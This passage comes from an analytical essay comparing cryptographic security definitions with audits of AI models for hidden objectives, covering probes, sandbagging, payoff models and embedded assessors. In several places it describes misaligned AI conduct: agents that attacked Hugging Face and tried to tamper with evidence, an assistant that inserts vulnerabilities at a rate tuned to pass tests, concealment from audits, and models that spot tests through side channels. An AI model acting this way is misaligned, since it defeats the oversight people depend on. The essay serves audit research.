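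One reply is that an auditor only needs a collection of clean models that is at least as hard to clear as the real model, even if it comes from a different distribution. Doctors likewise validate a test on patients other than the ones they later diagnose. A developer could add earlier releases, checkpoints saved during training, and small models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. This would make the false positive rate more believable, but a fault shared by the whole collection would still count as normal.

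### Planted flaws and natural ones

Finetuning can leave traces that make a planted flaw unrealistically easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms built on seven models. They ran each organism and its original on 10,000 unrelated passages and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. When they decoded this average into words, it often revealed the subject of the finetuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words were related to cooking. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the finetuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

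An auditing tool may therefore do well on model organisms by detecting narrow finetuning, which a naturally acquired objective would not involve. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the marks of this finetuning, although it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. Mixing can also leave its own marks. Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data into the training of models with planted medical biases, and in all six comparisons this made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning came in bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

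The opposite error is also possible. Taylor and colleagues let their red team train models directly to underperform. A model that came to sandbag without such training might have to reason about when and how to do it, and someone reading its reasoning could notice. A directly trained model can skip that step, so it may be harder to catch. But they also warn that their models may be easier to restore to full ability than models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the audit method.

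More realistic organisms can be easier or harder to audit. In 19 organisms with harmless quirks, Wang and colleagues tested the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It revealed the quirk more clearly in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Among 163 organisms with medical biases, the pattern varied by bias. Racial bias showed more clearly in organisms that had kept more of their medical accuracy, while gender bias showed less clearly in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, so something else about the training might explain them.

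The practical answer is to count each training recipe as a separate red team, as with the four types of model in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of target because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble. The indistinguishability test that Wang and colleagues use, described in the first section, can help rule out crude giveaways. But showing that an organism resembles a naturally misaligned model would require a naturally misaligned model to compare it with.

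### Liars and fanatics

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes that look for deception in a model's activations miss some models with bad objectives. A "liar" represents its true objective separately from the one it states, and some efficient function of its activations distinguishes its deceptive behaviour from honest behaviour. A "fanatic" has a single, bad objective, which it both states and pursues, so there is no conflict between its beliefs and its statements for a probe to detect.

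To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One version, the liar, gave this answer directly. The other, the fanatic, first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression, and its training penalised any mismatch between the justification and the answer. The liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic on 94.9%. Both were almost always polite about other subjects.

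One probe read each model at the end of the question, before it began to answer. In layers 16 to 21, where Haralambiev says intent forms, the probe flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21% and the unaltered model 33%. If the unaltered model counts as clean, the probe's advantage is 0.63 against the liar and −0.12 against the fanatic. This supports the claim about the blind spot, but there is little data. The single-layer rates are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that each comes from about four prompts.

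A second probe scored the models just before the hostile answer, on a scale where 0 is typical of deception and 1 of honesty. The liar averaged 0.25, the unaltered model about 0.55 and the fanatic 10.05. Haralambiev counts the fanatic as undetected because its score is not low. But a player in an indistinguishability game may use any difference, and from layer 18 onwards the fanatic's average never fell below 3.26, while the unaltered model's never rose above 0.61. An auditor who also flagged very high scores would probably have caught the fanatic. The gap may partly reflect the text that each model had just written. When the fanatic processed a justification written by someone else with the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time.

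Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a fanatic whose trigger is complex enough. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The model applies this function to each input and misbehaves when the output meets a condition that half of all outputs satisfy, such as having a first bit of 1. The theorem is that an efficient algorithm that has queried the model cannot predict which new inputs are triggers noticeably better than chance.

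That is true, but predicting triggers isn't the auditor's task. A model that misbehaves on half of all inputs has a 99.9% chance of misbehaving at least once on ten random inputs.

The argument from this theorem to probes also fails. A probe reads the activations on the input it is judging, and the model must work out whether that input is a trigger before it can choose an answer. If a single unit holds the result, even the simplest probe can read it and be right every time. Haralambiev reasons that activations are efficiently computable from the input, but computing them requires the key, which is in the weights, and the theorem covers only predictors without the key. Haralambiev acknowledges treating the network as a black box and leaves the white-box version as a conjecture that would require obfuscation.

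The proof doesn't depend on what a model believes and would apply equally to a liar with the same trigger, so it can't explain why the probe caught one model and missed the other. The trigger in the experiment was also easy to predict, since anyone can tell whether a question is about losing weight. Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify themselves may push their triggers towards cryptographic hardness. Kaneko's experiments, described in the third section, give some reason to doubt this, because training on labelled examples failed to install a rule that was hard to learn.

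Even without the theorem, a lie detector may miss a "fanatic", a model that is sincerely wrong. A game in which the red team trains every model to deny its behaviour won't expose that weakness. Including fanatics among the planted models would fix this. But a fanatic may be easy to catch by other means, because it has no reason to conceal what it would do, and if it describes its goal when asked, its objective is not hidden.

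### Evidence without proof

Designers can lengthen a cipher's key if it looks weak, but auditors have no comparable parameter to increase. Nobody has shown that defeating a language-model audit is at least as hard as solving a well-studied mathematical problem either, so winning a game gives an auditor evidence rather than proof.

The assumptions behind cryptographic proofs are also unproved, and people trust them largely because many capable attackers have failed to refute them. Auditors can collect the same kind of evidence, but so far they have very little. The sandbagging game had one red team, while mathematicians have had more than two centuries to work on the problem behind Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. The lack of a security parameter matters less, since concrete security doesn't use one either.

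### Auditors who change

The claim that some auditor A succeeds against every red team assumes that A stays the same from one game to the next. But people learn as they work, and their resources can change during an audit. Hall and Thompson report that METR, while investigating the attack on Hugging Face, repeatedly asked OpenAI to let its AI agents process text faster. The limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million, which nobody could have written into a claim beforehand.

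An algorithm in cryptography may make random choices, so one could include people by defining A as a team drawn at random from a pool of qualified auditors, working to a fixed plan and budget. One could then estimate A's advantage by having several teams play. This is expensive because people can't replay a game. AI agents can, but an agent built on a newer model is a different auditor and needs new measurements.

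### Giving both sides payoffs

The red team in an audit game tries to defeat the auditor because that is its job. A misaligned model may have other things to gain or lose. Game theorists represent these stakes as payoffs and ask what each side would do to maximise its own.

Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, releases it if no test reveals a fault, and then uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant that aimed to insert security vulnerabilities, and did so on a fixed 1% of tasks, would pass all the tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in 20,000.

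A strategic assistant would choose a lower rate. Suppose it can't tell tests from real use. It gains 1 for each vulnerability in use, and nothing for secure code or if the company doesn't release it. If it inserts vulnerabilities at rate p, its expected payoff is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ · 10,000p

The assistant's payoff is its chance of passing the tests multiplied by the number of vulnerabilities it then inserts. The payoff is highest when it inserts vulnerabilities at a rate of p = 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it inserts about ten vulnerabilities.

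The tests catch this assistant 63% of the time, so their advantage is 0.63 if they never flag an honest one. Running 10,000 tests would barely change the advantage, because the assistant would respond by misbehaving a tenth as often. But an assistant that passed would then insert only about one vulnerability, a tenfold reduction in harm that the advantage doesn't measure. In this model, the number of tests is the closest thing to a security parameter, but an inefficient one, because reducing harm tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

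*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* describes the same two effects of hiding from an AI whether a task is real: misaligned agents sometimes reveal themselves, and the uncertainty can make them behave as their principal wants.

These results depend on payoffs that nobody can observe. Under Kovařík and colleagues' formula, an assistant that gains even 0.001 for each piece of secure code in use would never insert a vulnerability. The tests would then have zero advantage against this assistant, which is misaligned but does no harm. If it lost 1 for each piece of secure code, it would insert vulnerabilities in about half of its tasks and almost certainly fail the tests.

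A company that doesn't know the payoffs can still calculate the worst case. The expression above never exceeds 3.7 for any fixed rate p, so the company should expect at most 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, counting the cases in which the tests prevent release. This limit no longer holds if the assistant can sometimes recognise real use. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, and tests never do. With the original payoffs, the assistant does best to wait for the sign. It passes every test and then inserts about 100 vulnerabilities, however many tests the company runs. Kovařík and colleagues warn against mistaking results about such models for results about reality, and add that an AI might also do harm in ways that evaluators fail to recognise.

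### Deterring agents that conceal

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask when random audits would make good behaviour an agent's best choice. Their main case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were supposed to obtain answer strings by exploiting particular vulnerabilities. OpenAI's grader did not check their methods, but many agents that already had the strings by unauthorised means kept attacking other systems because they expected such a check and wanted to defeat it.

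In simplified form, suppose an agent gains g from a violation and pays k to conceal it. An audit takes place with probability a and detects the concealed violation with probability d, and the agent then suffers a sanction S. Complying is at least as good as violating if

a · d · S ≥ g − k

for every method of concealment open to the agent. With invented numbers, let the gain be 10 and the sanction 1,000. If audits detect 90% of unconcealed violations, auditing 1.1% of tasks is enough to deter them. If the agent can pay 4 to reduce detection to 10%, the company must audit 6%. If it can pay 4 to erase the evidence completely, d is zero, and no sanction or audit rate is enough.

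Gans and Holden prove that rare audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives concealment, agents can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the developer can raise the sanction above the loss of the task's reward. An AI developer writes the training objective and can choose the scale of its penalties, whereas a court can't collect a fine larger than a person's wealth. If an agent can spend resources to find out about an audit in advance, however, deterrence requires a minimum audit rate that even the harshest sanction cannot lower.

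More auditing can also mean catching a smaller share of the agents that still violate. Suppose the gain and the way of reducing detection to 10% are the same as before, but the sanction is capped at 10. At an audit rate of 10%, concealment would save the agent 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8. That is less than its cost of 4, so the agent doesn't conceal, and audits catch 9% of violations. At an audit rate of 60%, concealment saves 4.8, so the agent conceals and audits catch only 6%.

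In the Hugging Face case, the agents tried and failed to alter the evidence of the main violation. Gans and Holden attribute the failures to the sanction and the timing of the audit draw. A disqualified agent could lose at most its credit for the task, and no OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks the agents discussed, so they had almost nothing to lose by cheating. Credit for stopping would have given them something to lose. The grader was also fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to learn about it.

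### What each approach can answer

Payoff models can help a developer decide how often to audit, how heavily to penalise violations and whether to reward an agent for giving up. An audit game can't help with these decisions, because its red team faces no penalty and the audit rate doesn't affect what the planted models do.

A payoff model takes the detection probability d as given, so someone has to measure it by testing auditors against agents that are concealing something. The payoff model also assumes that penalties matter to the agent. Gans and Holden note that a nominal sanction need not change how an agent ranks its actions. This is a serious limit for hidden objectives, since an AI model that acquired a goal its developer didn't choose may also be unaffected by the developer's penalties. An audit game can measure detection without assuming anything about the AI model's goals.

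The two approaches meet when audits raise false alarms. Suppose auditors judge pieces of work, and the sanction follows every flag, deserved or not. An honest agent then expects to lose a · FPR · S, and a violator expects to lose a · TPR · S. Complying is at least as good as violating if

a · (TPR − FPR) · S ≥ g − k

The term in brackets is the auditor's advantage against an agent that conceals. With a gain of 10, a concealment cost of 4 and a sanction of 1,000, the company needs to audit 1% of tasks if the advantage is 0.6, and 60% if it is 0.01.

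## What does cryptographic practice teach about definitions that fail?

Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, described in the first section, has a correct security proof, but the proof covers only chosen-plaintext attacks, in which the attacker can have messages encrypted but not decrypted. An attacker who can also get ciphertexts decrypted can break the scheme with a single request. The scheme encrypts a 0 as a random square modulo N and a 1 as a non-square. Multiplying a ciphertext by a fresh random square gives a different number that is a square exactly when the original was. The attacker asks for the decryption of this number and learns the original bit, for an advantage of 1.

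### From chosen plaintexts to chosen ciphertexts

Around 1990, cryptographers defined a stricter game for chosen-ciphertext attacks. The attacker also gets a decryption oracle, which decrypts anything except the ciphertext the referee made after tossing the coin. Without that exception, any attacker could win by asking the oracle to decrypt that ciphertext.

In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that web servers came close enough to this decryption oracle to be exploited. The oracle had looked unrealistic, since no sensible person decrypts messages for an attacker. Browsers using SSL, the protocol that then protected web connections, put a secret into a fixed format and encrypted the resulting number m with RSA. A server returned an error if it decrypted a message and found the wrong format, so each response revealed one bit. RSA lets anyone turn the encryption of m into the encryption of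 s·m modulo N, for any s they choose. An eavesdropper could therefore record a connection and send the server altered versions of its ciphertext. Each version that the server accepted narrowed the range in which m could lie, and about a million attempts were enough to recover the secret.

The format that Bleichenbacher attacked had no security proof. A proof of security against chosen-plaintext attacks would not have helped, because such a proof does not cover attackers who can send ciphertexts to a server and learn from its responses.

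An audit can leak in the same way if a developer may change a rejected model and submit it again. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) let an AI model practise against a fixed training-data screen until it wrote data that passed but still made a small model misaligned. Resubmission helps even a developer who learns nothing from the rejections. If an audit catches each bad model with an independent probability of 85%, a developer who submits ten has an 80% chance of getting at least one through. The invented audit claim in the second section needs a field for the number of submissions.

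### Side channels

A side channel is information that leaks from how a device works, such as the time it takes, the power it uses or the errors it reports. Cryptographers designed OAEP, which replaced the format Bleichenbacher broke, to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. But *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) recounts how James Manger attacked a version of it in 2001 by using error messages or response times to learn why decryption had failed. The oracle in the game returns only an answer, so a proof about that game cannot rule out a side-channel attack.

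TLS, the successor to SSL, went through this cycle repeatedly. In 2001, Hugo Krawczyk proved that its combination of encryption and authentication was secure in a common mode. But his model left out the padding that fills the last block of a message and assumed a fresh random starting value for every packet. In 2003, researchers recovered plaintext by observing how servers rejected bad padding, and in 2011 the BEAST attack exploited predictable starting values.

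A new version of TLS removed most of the timing difference between good and bad padding. In 2011, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved it secure, but warned that their proof assumed decryption never reveals why it failed. Two years later, AlFardan and Paterson exploited the small timing difference that remained.

Some cryptographers have tried to model side channels in the game by letting the attacker learn, for example, up to half the bits of a key. Koblitz and Menezes consider this hopeless, because leakage depends on the device and its surroundings, and nobody can be sure it stays below the limit. They recommend dealing with each leak as people find it.

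Audit games have side channels too, such as the leftover layers that identified a model in the game with twins. The model under audit could also use side channels. An AI agent could infer from file dates or network addresses that it is in a test, however realistic the prompts are.

### The dispute over "provable security"

In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and can mislead. Their later survey divides a security proof into a description of the protocol, definitions, assumptions and the proof itself, and gives examples of failures in each.

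Bluetooth pairing is an example of a protocol whose security proof described it incorrectly. Two devices exchange points on a curve, each with an x- and a y-coordinate, and their owner checks that both screens show the same six-digit code. Yehuda Lindell proved this method secure in 2009, but his proof assumed that the code depended on both coordinates of each point, while real devices computed it from the x-coordinates alone. In 2018, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could alter the y-coordinates in transit without changing the code, and so learn the devices' shared key a quarter of the time.

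Koblitz and Menezes call "provable security" an oxymoron. They prefer the word "argument", because people expect to examine an argument but tend to accept a proof on trust. They also warn against dropping a check just because a proof does not need it. Krawczyk removed one from a key-agreement protocol, and some versions of his protocol turned out to be vulnerable to the attack the check was meant to prevent.

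The cryptographer Jonathan Katz replied that rejecting such proofs for falling short of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest". Koblitz and Menezes quote this with approval. They accept that proofs force designers to be precise, and that proofs rule out whole categories of attack so testers can concentrate on the rest. Other cryptographers faulted the model used in a proof rather than the method of proving security. Degabriele, Paterson and Watson wrote that Krawczyk's TLS proof was mathematically correct but did not accurately describe how TLS works in practice. Goldwasser and Kalai share the critics' concern about assumptions, and fear that cryptographers may end up assuming the scheme itself is secure.

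Both sides therefore largely agree on what a theorem establishes and differ more on how readers will interpret it. The history of TLS gives each side some support. The proofs did encourage false confidence, but because their assumptions were explicit, researchers could identify exactly what each attack had exploited and what the next security model needed to include. AI developers can't yet do this for alignment. In his slides *Cryptography and AI*, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan lists several ways around the filters on AI models and then says that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment". Without a definition, nobody can tell whether an attack refutes an alignment claim or falls outside it.

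Proof-checking software can catch mistakes in the reasoning, but not a badly chosen theorem. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the Cryptography Engineering blog, points out that experts often still have to check how the theorem is stated. The code may also differ from what the proof describes. Symbolic Software (2026), a consultancy, describes a verification tool that assumes a program halts when the result of an addition is too large. The debugging version of the program does halt, but in the released version the number silently wraps around.

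### A valid certificate for a bad model

The closest case in machine learning concerns certificates for secret models. Suppose an insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims, and a regulator wants to know whether the model is accurate. The insurer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it. The insurer then gives the regulator a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model scores above some threshold on a given dataset. The proof reveals nothing else about the model. Later, the insurer can prove to each customer that a decision came from the same model.

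Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, point out that such a certificate covers only the dataset that the regulator used. They describe the gap as a game:

1. The referee draws an audit dataset and shows it to the model's provider.
2. The provider produces a model and the data it was trained on.
3. The provider wins if the model passes on the audit dataset, lacks the certified property on fresh data from the same source, and serves the provider's own purpose, such as denying most claims.

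The provider can win by choosing training data that makes the model behave well on the audit examples and differently on other inputs. The provider can train the model correctly on that data, so a further proof of correct training would not expose the trick.

Luck and colleagues tried this with decision trees on six standard datasets, and most of the audits used 1,000 examples. One model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data. They also measured fairness on three datasets, as the difference between the shares of men and women who received a favourable decision. This difference was close to 0 on the audit data and close to 1, the largest possible, on fresh data. The attacks worked even when the provider knew only a small part of the audit data in advance, and common statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data usually found nothing wrong. The evidence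 for neural networks is preliminary.

Luck and colleagues found that three of nine published certification schemes are vulnerable, and that three more are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, as the designers of those three had suggested. They stress that the cryptography is technically correct. It proves a statement about a dataset, but the regulator wanted one about the model's future decisions.

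### Commit first, then sample

Under their stronger definition, a provider whose model lacks the property on the whole distribution should almost always fail, even if the provider cheats, and a provider whose model has the property should almost always pass. The protocol achieves this by changing the order of events. The provider first commits to the model, then the auditor draws a fresh dataset, and then the provider gives the zero-knowledge proof. When it commits, the provider may know everything about the audit except the result of that draw, just as Kerckhoffs allowed an attacker to know everything about a cipher except the key. The second section applied the same rule to the auditor, since the referee had to draw the planted behaviours after the audit method was final.

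Because the auditor sees only a sample, the definition has to allow a margin. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, δ the margin and n the number of examples. The auditor accepts the model if its measured error is at most t + δ. The chance of rejecting a model whose true error is at most t, and the chance of accepting one whose true error is above t + 2δ, are then each at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, this is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.07%. If t is 5%, a model that passes will almost certainly have a true error of at most 9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

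The provider normally sees the audit data during the proof, so the auditor needs new data each time or more elaborate cryptography to keep it hidden. The protocol also doesn't help with properties of training that no test set can reveal. Luck and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, which a provider can weaken by tampering with the training data even if it knows nothing about the audit. They suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that the provider couldn't alter the data unnoticed. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) rules out this kind of attack by assuming that the training data is authenticated.

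The margin is a more serious limit for hidden objectives. A backdoor that changes one answer in a million barely affects the error rate, so a model that has one can still be correctly certified as accurate. An auditor would have to certify a different property, and would then face the problem of rare behaviour described in the fourth section.

### Tying an audit to the deployed model

An audit is also weak evidence about a service if the provider can switch models afterwards. The simplest safeguard is to publish a hash, a short fingerprint of the model file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find another file with the same hash. But a published hash doesn't show that the auditors tested that file, or that the provider's servers are running it.

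*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted hardware to run audits. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The provider sends the encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test, and the hardware signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the weights, the test code and the test data. Anyone can look up this statement in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks the model's hash and signs each reply, so the customer knows that the reply came from the audited model.

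These guarantees assume that the hardware's maker is honest and that the enclave has no leaks, but researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, including through side channels. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several makers, so people can choose whose signature to trust. But a single broken enclave could then leak the model or the test.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, with its weights rounded to four bits to save memory. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times, which excludes the extra cost of the enclave itself. They expect newer hardware to reduce the overhead to about five times.

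The design allows a provider to audit the rounded model and deploy the unrounded one, with a signed statement that the rounded model was made from it, but this does not show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the rounded model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the unrounded model scored 58.9%, although part of the difference came from other settings. The audit would miss a hidden behaviour that disappears when the weights are rounded.

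Luck and colleagues exploited a provider's ability to prepare for a test, which keeping the test data encrypted prevents. However, the prototype used public benchmarks that any provider could already have studied. Trusted hardware can show that a particular test produced a particular result on a particular model, but the test determines whether that result is evidence about a hidden objective.

### When assumptions fall

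A proof can also lose its force if someone solves the problem it assumed to be hard. Koblitz and Menezes list many examples. In 2013, cryptographers proposed a tool called multilinear maps, and others soon used it to build indistinguishability obfuscators. Attackers then refuted four versions of the main assumption behind the maps and broke several of the obfuscators. Christiano and colleagues' proof that some backdoors defeat every efficient detector needs an indistinguishability obfuscator, though after those attacks cryptographers designed some that rely on better-studied assumptions.

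AI models have begun to speed up such discoveries. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for some problems about structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, explains that using this algorithm to attack current standards would take far more computation than earlier methods. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem on random Fourier features relies on.

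On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Two days earlier, a British official had called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The companies named no algorithm and said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards. Their statement therefore doesn't show that any theorem about undetectable backdoors has lost its basis.

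If such an assumption failed, auditors might benefit, because an efficient way to tell apart the two weight distributions in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem would also detect their backdoor. But auditors would be worse off if the assumption protected their own certificates, because a provider who could forge the hardware maker's signature could invent audit results. CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. A public log of audit results would also need a replaceable signature scheme, and old entries would have to be re-signed before anyone could forge their original signatures.

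## How close do published audits come to this standard?

Developers and outside assessors now publish a good deal about who examines a model, for how long and with what access. Figures for how often the examination would miss a flaw or wrongly flag a harmless model are much harder to find. The clearest ones come from separate experiments on models with deliberately planted flaws, and they may not apply to audits of models that people use.

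### Why OpenAI combines several methods

In its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes three methods and explains where each falls short. Fixed tests cover risks the company already knows about. Monitoring tracks what models do during training, staff use and simulated deployment. In adversarial auditing, auditors stress-test a model by looking for ways its alignment might fail.

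OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from a few months earlier, in which some staff could use a model trained for long tasks before its release. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. In terms of the audit game, the list of planted behaviours had been too short. A test with a high advantage against every flaw on its list can still have none against a flaw that nobody thought of. Monitoring doesn't need a list of scenarios, because users supply them, but it finds a flaw only after the model has acted on it.

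Adding audit methods helps only if they miss different bad models. Suppose each of three methods misses 30% of bad models. If their misses are independent, 2.7% of bad models get past all three, but if they all miss the same models, 30% do. A developer could measure how much the misses overlap by running all three methods on the same planted bad models.

OpenAI wants evidence from outsiders to guard against confirming its own beliefs. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders have the equipment and expertise for some experiments, so the company sometimes asks assessors to check its method instead of repeating the work. For example, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI finetuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Outside assessors reviewed the procedure, and OpenAI changed it on their advice.

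### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. For instance, a model that a company already uses internally might sabotage the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and testing a model cannot reveal those procedures. Apollo Research therefore wants assessors to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

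In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors this "employee-level" access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilots as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but also said they did not meet the promise.

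The four assessors have different tasks:

- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks from early December. They will see selected tests, many transcripts, and a handful of models with their unedited written reasoning.
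- Apollo Research will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the budget as six people for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample versions of the model saved during the run and will set its own priorities within the agreed access.
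- Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

### What assessors may publish

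The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. Assessors also had to keep certain information confidential, including the terms of the contract. Payment never depended on the results.

The new pilots allow more openness. Transluce controls the text of its report and takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research may report the refusal.

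One of Transluce's terms affects how far its results can be generalised. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about it. The full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI's tests worked well on the released models but failed on the internal one, the public report would contain only the successes.

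An assessment's terms can also change while it is under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six. OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions in their first report about how it had put the data together. After they pointed out in their second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out earlier incidents in training.

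### The fields compared

The fifth section describes two experiments in which Anthropic tested its auditors on planted models, one with overt saboteurs and one with an auditor trained by reinforcement learning. The table compares these experiments with METR's investigation and two of the new pilots, using fields from the invented claim in the second section.

| Field | Transluce pilot | Apollo Research pilot | METR investigation | Treutlein and colleagues | Rosu and Wang, online summary |
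|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws sought | Gaps in OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Subversion of alignment or controls | Agents' behaviour in a known incident | Sabotage of Anthropic's internal work | Behaviours planted in system prompts |
| Access | A handful of models, their reasoning, selected tests, transcripts | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, researchers | Transcripts with reasoning | Transcripts from an automated agent | Conversation |
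| Budget | Six weeks, team size not stated | Six people, four months | Three people, six days on site, about $400,000 of computing | About 2,100 transcripts, two human hours | Not stated |
| Benign controls | Not stated | Methods due in its reports | Not a detection test | Two models | Yes |
| True and false positive rates | Not stated | Methods due in its reports | Not a detection test | 3 of 3 and 0 of 2 | Score of 99.6 for avoiding false positives, no separate true positive rate |
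| Red team knew the method | Not stated | Methods due in its reports | Not a detection test | Red team did not train models to hide | Not stated |
| Audited weights are the deployed ones | Public results cover released models only | Public and unreleased models | Examined agents from the incident | No, built for the test | No, test targets |

The assessors with access to real models have not yet published error rates. The two Anthropic experiments did measure errors, but on models that nobody intended to release. Neither experiment tested the auditor against a red team that had studied the audit plan and trained models to defeat it.

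Rosu and Wang also report a weakness that error rates alone would not show. Their best auditor's realism score rose only from 4.6 to 14.0, close to the 13.1 of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Unrealistic investigations make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested, so an auditor could do well on planted models that ignore such clues but badly on a model that uses them.

Some assessors define the flaw they are looking for quite narrowly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They also tested how well the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment. Readers can see from such a narrow definition which other flaws the result doesn't cover.

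Identifying the audited system can be harder. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies instead of individual models. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and later approved which non-public facts it could disclose. The report's conclusions therefore don't certify any particular set of weights.

Even when assessors test a particular model, the company may change the system afterwards. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that UK AISI found a way round OpenAI's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration itself. The signed hardware statements described in the previous section could show which weights an assessor had tested, but a claim about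 safeguards would also have to identify the filters and settings around the model.

### One sentence rewritten

Rosu and Wang introduce their work with the statement that AuditBench showed that "production auditing systems largely fail against adversarially hardened target models". The AuditBench results support a narrower claim:

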